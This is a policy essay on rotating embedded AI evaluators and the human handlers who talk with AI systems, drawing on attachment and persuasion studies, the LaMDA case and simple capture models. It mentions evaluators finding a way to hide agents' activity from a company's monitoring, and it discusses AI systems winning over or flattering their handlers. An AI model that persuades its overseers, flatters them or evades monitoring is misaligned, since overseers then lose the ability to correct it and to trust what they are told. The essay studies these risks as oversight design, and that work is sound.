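METR's staff also don't work for a public body. When a bank examiner's term ends, the regulator picks the next one, and the bank has no formal say. But OpenAI in many cases approves each member of its evaluators' teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Under those terms, each rotation would give OpenAI a chance to reject people it expected to be strict. A company may need to reject someone who poses a security risk, but it should have to give the evaluator its reasons in writing.

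Evaluators inside AI companies also differ from bank examiners in having no rotation rule. This difference is smaller than it seems, because US regulators rotate mainly the senior people on a bank's team. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, whereas "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". The OCC averages 36 examiners per large bank, which supports his point about team size.

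Small resident teams exist elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each plant. But a nuclear plant changes slowly, while an AI company keeps introducing new models and giving them new tools. Six people struggling to keep up will depend more on the company to tell them what matters, and replacing some of them with newcomers would temporarily increase that dependence.

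### What the proposals and rules cover

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, make the most direct case for rotation at AI companies. They suggest that evaluators could rotate between successive reviews and observe a cooling-off period before joining the company they assessed or one of its competitors. They present both as options, and warn that rotation reduces continuity and requires enough qualified people.

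Their minimum requirements for independence don't include rotation. Evaluators should control what their reports say, disclose conflicts of interest, and avoid significant business ties with the company or payments that depend on their findings.

Charnock and colleagues also want assessments to be continuous, because AI companies change too quickly for occasional visits. This complicates the rotation proposal. A continuous assessment has no gaps, so a rule that moves people "between reviews" would never take effect. The rule would have to set a term in months or by the number of public reports, which they want at least every quarter. Eight quarterly reports, for example, would make a two-year term.

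AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on 18 September, sets five conditions, including access equal to that of senior employees, protection from retaliation, and funding that continues even if the findings embarrass the company. Rotation is not among the five. The Forum does ask companies to bring in several evaluators and let them say where they disagree, which could provide some of the benefit of a fresh look without replacing anyone.

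The White House accord of late September 2026 leaves rotation to the companies. Under it, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary and one page long, and Reuters reports that it does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore keep the same evaluator indefinitely, or change evaluators every month, without breaking its promise.

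SB 315 in Illinois goes further by requiring large AI developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules on safety frameworks. With annual audits, a legislature could write a simple rotation rule that limits how many consecutive audits one person leads, as the FDIC does for examinations of small banks. Such a limit would not automatically cover voluntary arrangements like METR's, which may give an evaluator much closer contact with a company than a yearly audit does.

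### Too few people and too many secrets

Rotation requires replacements, and few organisations can do this work. METR has staff at Anthropic and an agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI's other evaluators specialise in different areas, so Goodfire could not simply take over Apollo's assessment. Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to increase the supply of evaluators over time. Until then, each person who moves into an AI company leaves one fewer to test models before release or do research.

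It is less clear how long a newcomer takes to become useful. METR found a way to hide agents' activity from Anthropic's monitoring by changing a single setting, and described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. This suggests local knowledge matters a lot. But the METR employee who tested that monitoring was there for only three weeks, and the two researchers at OpenAI also found new weaknesses in three weeks. Newcomers can evidently do good work quickly when they have one system to test and staff to explain it.

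These successes don't show what the newcomers missed. In the Hugging Face investigation, the team received a more complete set of transcripts only on its last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Someone who already knew how OpenAI stored its records might have asked for the more complete set on the first day.

Knowledge of an AI company also goes out of date unusually fast. OpenAI was expanding its monitoring system while METR and Redwood were testing it. Much of what an evaluator knows when they leave after two years is already out of date, so rotation may waste less knowledge here than in a foreign ministry, where a language stays useful for a whole career. The remaining loss depends heavily on the length of the term. If a newcomer needs two months to learn the systems, that takes up half of a four-month assessment but a twelfth of a two-year one.

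Secrecy may be a bigger obstacle to rotation than the time new evaluators need to learn the job. Reuters reports that AI companies fear evaluators will carry valuable information to rivals. One measure discussed in October would have stopped evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Taken literally, that ban still allows rotation. An evaluator could leave Anthropic on Friday and start at OpenAI on Monday without working at both at the same time. But the ban makes handovers harder, because once she had started at OpenAI she could not go back to Anthropic to help her successor. A company worried about secrets will also probably want a gap longer than a weekend, since the evaluator would still remember what she had just learned. The shortage of people makes a longer gap harder to arrange.

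Suppose three companies each want six resident evaluators at all times. They need 18 people in total, whether evaluators stay put or move directly from one company to another. If each evaluator serves for one year and must then wait a year before entering a rival, half the evaluators are always waiting, so the companies need a pool of 36. With two-year terms and the same wait, they need 27. Evaluators can do other work while they wait.

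The ban could do more damage if it applied to organisations instead of individuals. METR would then have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies would compete for very few evaluators. METR agreed to work at OpenAI a month after Anthropic announced its team, so it apparently faces no such ban.

An evaluator can rotate back to her own organisation's office, do research or test models that are already public, and later return to the company she knows. This protects secrets better than moving her to a rival company, and it resembles the alternation that worked at medical-device plants. Charnock and colleagues add that strict limits on an evaluator's next job could make her less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

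To protect secrets, an agreement may forbid evaluators to take copies of their notes off site, or require them to delete the notes when they finish. Their successors then lose the record of doubtful decisions. The company could instead keep the notes on its premises in a store that only the evaluators can open, and the next team could read them there after making its own first list of concerns.

### New people or a new evaluator

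METR could rotate its own staff at Anthropic without renegotiating its access. With two-year terms, it could replace two of the six evaluators every eight months, so at least four would always know the systems. Rotation would break personal ties and allow a fresh look. But the newcomers would share an employer with the people whose work they were checking, and METR would still want to keep its access to Anthropic.

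Replacing METR with another organisation would remove that interest in staying. The new organisation would probably also ask different questions, as new audit firms did in Europe. That may be more useful in AI than in auditing, because the methods are much less settled. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. One organisation could therefore miss a lot, perhaps for reasons unrelated to capture.

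At Anthropic, however, a new organisation might start with weaker rights. The company told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and build a working relationship. Replacing METR, which can publish without approval, could therefore bring in an evaluator that needs it. Evaluators would also learn that publication rights depend on getting along with the company. If a law or contract requires a change of organisation, it should give the successor the same rights from the first day.

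The company would also have to replace METR, with even fewer candidates to choose from than a multinational company has when looking for an audit firm. If the company could choose the replacement freely, mandatory rotation would give it an excuse to drop a demanding evaluator.

For these reasons, rotating individuals is the better choice for now. While the first organisation stays, a second could provide outside criticism by examining a sample of the same evidence and reaching its own conclusions. OpenAI's four agreements mostly don't do this, because each evaluator has a different task. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cheaper version, in which the evaluator's staff who don't work inside the company periodically review the findings. These reviewers would have no friends among the company's staff, but they would need permission to see the confidential evidence, because they couldn't tell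 from the finished report alone what it had left out.

### Access, money and choice

The clearest evidence of pressure on embedded evaluators comes from METR and Redwood themselves. After the Hugging Face investigation, they said they had revised their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They stood by the findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. They also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

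The concern that companies might stop inviting investigators is reasonable, since the public would then learn less. It did not come from long acquaintance with the company, because the team spent only six days on site. Any replacement would have had the same reason to be tactful.

Control over information has a similar effect. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused. If OpenAI chose the same contacts for Apollo's successor, the successor would hear the same accounts. A new team would need to be free to choose its own contacts to benefit fully from its independence.

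Rotation doesn't change who pays either. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. According to the evaluators' open letter, embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. If Accenture replaced everyone on Faculty's team, the new people would still work for a firm that wants to keep Anthropic as a partner. Replacing Accenture would end that conflict, but another firm that Anthropic chose and paid would also have a reason to please Anthropic. METR's outside funding protects it from this pressure better than any tenure cap could.

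A cooling-off period would reduce the influence that hoping for a job at an AI company has on evaluators, though it would make them somewhat harder to recruit. But a rule that covers only individuals would not stop the company from buying an entire evaluation organisation. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If such a deal went ahead after an assessment, all the evaluators would join the company without applying for jobs. The cooling-off rule should therefore cover acquisitions and large investments as well as employment.

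The reforms that worked for pollution audits in Gujarat address these problems more directly. An outside body could assign evaluators, pay them from a common fund and have someone else recheck part of their work. Random assignment would achieve less with so few qualified evaluators, but the company would no longer decide who got the work or whether to pay for more of it.

Until such a body exists, a guaranteed minimum term would probably protect evaluators more than a maximum one. If METR knew it could stay at Anthropic for two years whatever it published, it would have less to lose from a harsh report in the first month. The agreement could still let Anthropic remove an individual for a security breach, as long as METR chose the replacement.

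## Rotating the people who talk with an AI system

A guaranteed two-year stay at Anthropic would protect METR from the company, but it could also leave one METR employee talking to the same AI model for two years, and she could come under the model's influence.

An AI system can influence its handler slowly, through attachment that builds over weeks of conversation, or quickly, through persuasion within a single conversation. Short terms limit attachment because handlers leave before it has gone far. They do much less against persuasion, since a new handler is exposed to it on her first day and every rotation exposes another person.

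Either kind of influence becomes capture once it changes what the handler does, for example if she leaves a fault out of her report to protect the system.

### Attachment over weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that joked, claimed feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. They randomised which version people talked to, whether they discussed emotional topics or UK policy, and whether the model remembered their earlier conversations.

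In the first session, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points. Their attachment grew over the same weeks. Each Friday, they rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, and the average rose by about 1.9 points a week, slightly faster with the warmer versions. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access to the model, so it may partly be a reaction to that loss.

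About 23% of participants grew more attached to the AI while liking it less. A handler who honestly reports liking the system less could therefore still be reluctant to see it shut down.

After four weeks, people who had used the warm versions also scored about 5 points higher than those who had used the cold ones on a measure of belief that AI systems are really conscious. In a separate trial, in which 1,506 people had a single session, the warm versions made no significant difference to this belief a month later. Repeated use seems to matter, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomise people between the two trials, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the results within each one.

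*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was randomly assigned to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal topics. People who used it for longer each day were more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the trial.

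The link between longer use and dependence is only a correlation. Participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so dependence may have led to longer use as well as resulted from it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Dependence averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week, but people who scored high then tended to score high at the end, so an agency might be able to spot the most susceptible handlers early.

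The two trials produced conflicting evidence on whether keeping conversations impersonal would help. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed emotional topics came to rely on the AI more than those who discussed policy. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people given personal topics were slightly less dependent than those who could talk about anything.

Participants in both trials spent very little time with the AI. In the British trial they had at most about three and a half hours of conversation over the month, and in the other the average was about two and a half. A full-time handler could exceed that on her first day. Neither trial can separate the effect of total hours of contact from the effect of returning to the same system week after week. If attachment depends on total hours, she might become as attached in days as these volunteers did in a month, and rotating her after three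 months would be far too late. If it depends on returning week after week, the trials are a better guide to her case.

### Persuasion within one conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with unusually persuasive people. Its four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated how far they agreed with a UK policy, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

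Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the policies and prepared in advance for cash prizes, moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional fundraisers did. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

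In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Fundraisers who had worked for a firm that used to collect for the charity raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

People were also bad at noticing when a persuader misled them. Whether they felt their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of inaccurate claims in the conversation. So a handler's impression that a system has been honest with her is weak evidence that it has been.

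These results show what AI systems can do when told to persuade. A system under review may have no such instruction, and the experiments did not test how often a system changes its own handler's opinion of it. Participants also did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A handler does know, but this may not protect her much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

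In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments re-rated the policies, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. But a handler keeps talking to the system, which could renew the effect each day. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations among the topics that still need study.

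Limiting an AI to messages about as long and as slow as the debaters' did help. The AI then persuaded people no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. It still changed people's minds, so such a limit would reduce fast influence without removing it. The limit would also stop a handler from seeing how the system normally behaves, so it suits questions about the system's own future better than general testing.

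### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

The best-known case of a handler taking a system's side happened at Google. In autumn 2021, Blake Lemoine, an engineer in its Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, an unreleased chatbot system, to test whether it used discriminatory or hateful language. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that Lemoine noticed it talking about its rights and personhood and decided to press further.

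In April 2022 Lemoine sent senior executives a document asking whether LaMDA was sentient. Two of Google's leaders looked into his claims and rejected them. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered unethical conduct at Google. The company put him on leave in June, and he went public. Cyprus Mail's *Google fires software engineer who claimed its AI chatbot is sentient* (2022) reports that Google dismissed him in July for violating its policies and called his claims "wholly unfounded".

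Lemoine's case doesn't clearly show either slow or fast influence. CNN (2022) reported that he made his claim after exchanging thousands of messages with LaMDA, which points to slow influence. But Lemoine said that what "led me down the rabbit hole" was a single exchange in which LaMDA said it didn't need money because it was an AI. He also said he had reached his conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist, and Tiku thinks his background may have predisposed him to believe in LaMDA. A three-month term would have rotated him out before he wrote to the executives, though perhaps not before he was convinced.

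Blake Lemoine remained loyal to LaMDA even when he lost his post. Shortly before Google cut off his account, he asked a mailing list of 200 people to take good care of LaMDA in his absence. A handler who has been rotated out can likewise still campaign for a system he can no longer talk to.

Striking conversations don't always have this effect. Blaise Agüera y Arcas wrote that he felt "the ground shift under" his feet when talking with LaMDA, but he was one of the two leaders who rejected Lemoine's claims.

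A handler who concludes that a system is conscious is not necessarily captured, just as a diplomat accused of clientitis may only be reporting something unwelcome. The organisation needs a way to check the handler's claim independently. Google had one, according to a company statement in Engadget's *Google fires researcher who claimed LaMDA AI was sentient*, which said that LaMDA had been through 11 reviews. The organisation should also take the handler's report seriously. Blake Lemoine, the researcher Google fired, told NPR in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2022) that a vice president laughed at him when he raised the question of a soul. Other handlers who hear of such a reaction may keep similar concerns to themselves.

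### Three-month terms against two-year terms

All this evidence concerns volunteers, ordinary users or one engineer. A brief search found no study of whether professional handlers come under the influence of the systems they work with. The closest work is about the welfare of red-teamers, who try to provoke harmful output from AI systems. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) deals with their mental health and recommends routines for stepping out of the role after each session. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) warns that monitoring their wellbeing can become entangled with workplace surveillance. A weekly questionnaire about handlers' attachment to the system would have the same problem, because those who fear losing their posts will deny feeling attached.

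The following example compares one handler who stays for 24 months with eight who serve three months each. The rates in it are invented, because nobody has measured how often handlers come under the system's influence.

Suppose that influence is slow. It takes hold at a steady rate of 5% a month and lasts until the handler leaves. The chance that she is still free of it after t months is e^(−0.05t), which is about 95% after one month and 30% after 24. Averaging this over a term of T months and subtracting the result from 1 gives the share of the time she spends under influence:

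1 − (1 − e^(−0.05T)) / (0.05T).

For a 24-month term, this is 1 − 0.699/1.2, or about 42%. For a three-month term, it is 1 − 0.139/0.15, or about 7%.

Now suppose that influence is fast. Each new handler has a 10% chance of being won over in her first conversation, and if she resists then, she resists for good. Whoever is in the post on a given day has a 10% chance of being under influence, however long the terms are. But with eight handlers, the system has a 57% chance of winning over at least one, since the probability that all eight resist is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

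With slow influence, the chance that nobody succumbs is e^(−1.2), or 30%, whether one person or eight people talk with the AI system, because they are exposed for 24 months in total either way.

| | One handler for 24 months | Eight handlers for three months each |
|---|---|---|
| Slow influence: share of time under influence | 42% | 7% |
| Slow influence: chance that it reaches at least one handler | 70% | 70% |
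| Fast influence: share of time under influence | 10% | 10% |
| Fast influence: chance that it reaches at least one handler | 10% | 57% |

The share of time a handler spends under influence matters most when harm accumulates, as when the handler's routine reports keep understating a fault. It is also the chance that the handler is under influence on a day when something important comes up unexpectedly. The chance of influencing at least one handler matters when one person can do serious damage in a single act, such as deleting the only record of a fault or leaking confidential material.

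Rotation doesn't improve that second measure in either case, and it makes the measure much worse when influence is fast. Before an organisation starts rotating handlers, it should therefore make sure that none of them can do anything irreversible alone.

Other assumptions would change these figures. If attachment hardly grows at first and then speeds up, three-month terms would limit it even more. If fast influence wears off, however, rotation could do harm. If a handler who is won over recovers after three months, a single handler would spend on average only 1.25% of the two years under influence (10% × 3/24), while three-month terms would keep the figure at 10%. The follow-up to the persuasion experiments makes some fading plausible, at least for people who stop discussing the subject. But if every conversation carries a new risk of being won over, fast influence builds up over a term much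 as slow influence does, and short terms would help.

### How a model differs from a bank

When an examiner leaves a bank, her successor has to build a new relationship with the bank's managers, some of whom may also have changed. A new handler of an AI system, however, meets the same model as her predecessor did. Whatever appealed to her predecessor may well appeal to her, especially if the organisation hires people with similar backgrounds.

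The 57% figure assumes that the handlers react independently of one another. At the other extreme, the model wins over either all eight or none. The chance of any capture is then only 10%, but if it happens, every handler during the two years is captured and rotation has achieved nothing. Choosing handlers who differ in temperament and outlook makes it less likely that all eight are won over.

One advantage of meeting the same model is that a second handler can start from the same point as the first and ask the same questions, which no regulator can do with a bank manager. When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine told her that she had never treated it like a person, so it had given her the answer it thought she wanted. She tried again with his guidance, and the conversation went smoothly.

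If he was right about why the answers changed, the same explanation could apply to the answers he got. Kirk and colleagues found that making their model warmer also made it much more sycophantic, meaning it more often told users what they wanted to hear. Comparing handlers who work separately is one way to find out how much a system's behaviour depends on the person talking to it.

Some systems keep a memory of earlier conversations, so a newcomer may inherit her predecessor's relationship with the system. The organisation can clear the memory at each handover if it first saves a copy as evidence. In the British trial, memory had little effect on attachment, although people whose model remembered them saw it as slightly more of a friend and thought AI seemed somewhat more conscious. Each model remembered only its conversations with one person, so the trial can't show what happens when a system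 carries over what it learned from one handler to the next.

A company may also replace a model before its handler reaches any tenure cap. The persuasion experiments ran for seven months, from October 2025 to May 2026, and used both Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, so a two-year limit on time with one version might never apply to anyone. If the new version has the same name and a similar manner, the handler's attachment may carry over to it. The cap should count the handler's time with every version, or the company will repeat the OCC's mistake of counting an examiner's move to a new subject at the same bank as a rotation.

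### What leaves with the handler

Someone who has worked with a model for months knows which mistakes it tends to make and how it usually words a refusal, and can tell when an answer is unusual for it. It is unclear how long this takes to learn. If a newcomer's first two weeks are useless, they take up 15% of a three-month term, and slow influence at the rate used above affects another 7%. For a six-month term, the figures are 8% and 14%. The totals are almost the same, so an organisation that finds three-month terms disruptive loses little by doubling them.

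A departing handler can write down some of this knowledge, such as a fixed set of questions with the model's usual answers. Her successor can ask the questions again after each update and compare the answers. It is harder to pass on a sense of which odd remarks are worth pursuing without also passing on opinions. Lemoine's guidance helped Tiku get more out of LaMDA, but it also led her towards the sort of conversation he had been having.

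Rotating handlers when a new version arrives seems to disrupt less, because much of what the old handler knew is about to go out of date. The organisation should still stagger the replacements, because a team made up entirely of newcomers might not notice if the new version is worse than the old one.

### Handlers who have no vote

Even if a captured handler has no say in the ruling, she still chooses which conversations to hold and which parts to report.

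Lemoine had no power to decide what happened to LaMDA and could only try to persuade those who did. The document he sent them, *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), presents a single long interview, but he explains at the end that he and a collaborator assembled it from nine conversations held on two days. They shortened the material, changed the order in places and reworded some of their own questions. During the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA that the interview was meant to convince more engineers that LaMDA was a person.

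He disclosed all of this, marked the reworded questions, kept LaMDA's answers verbatim and linked to the full transcripts. Even so, an executive who read only the interview would have seen one consistent character, although a note after it says that LaMDA's personalities could vary between conversations. A less careful handler could give a far more misleading picture using only real answers.

Deciders can protect themselves by reading a random sample of the transcripts, drawn by someone other than the handler, alongside the handler's selection. Suppose ten of a handler's 200 conversations contain something worrying and she reports none of them. A random sample of 20 has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of the ten, though no sample can include a conversation she avoided having.

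Rotating the people who talk with an AI system eventually addresses gaps in their questioning, because a successor may ask what her predecessor did not. Rotation works well against slow influence but poorly against fast influence, and the organisation may have to wait months for the successor to arrive.

Rotating the deciders does little to limit the system's influence if they never talk to it. It is more useful against their reluctance to reverse an earlier ruling and any habit of trusting a particular handler. Deciders are also easier to replace than handlers because they need to know less about a model's quirks. But they need to treat similar systems alike, and frequent changes would make that harder. A reasonable compromise is to bring in a new decider when an earlier decision is being reconsidered, and otherwise to keep deciders in place longer than handlers.

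Using several handlers at once exposes differences between them immediately. If three handlers each have an independent 10% chance of being won over at the start, the chance that at least two are won over is only 2.8%. Adding handlers without rotating them is much less effective against slow influence. If all three start together and stay for 24 months, at least two of them are under influence about 40% of the time, hardly better than the 42% for a single handler. With three-month terms, the figure drops to about 2%.

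Several handlers on short terms are therefore a much stronger safeguard than either measure alone. They should write their reports before comparing notes, and the deciders should see each report, because a summary could leave out a lone handler's disagreement. The arrangement is expensive and involves many people. Three posts with six-month terms need 12 handlers over two years. If the system has a 10% chance of winning over each new handler, it has a 72% chance of winning over at least one. The organisation should expect this to happen, which is another reason to limit what one handler can do alone.
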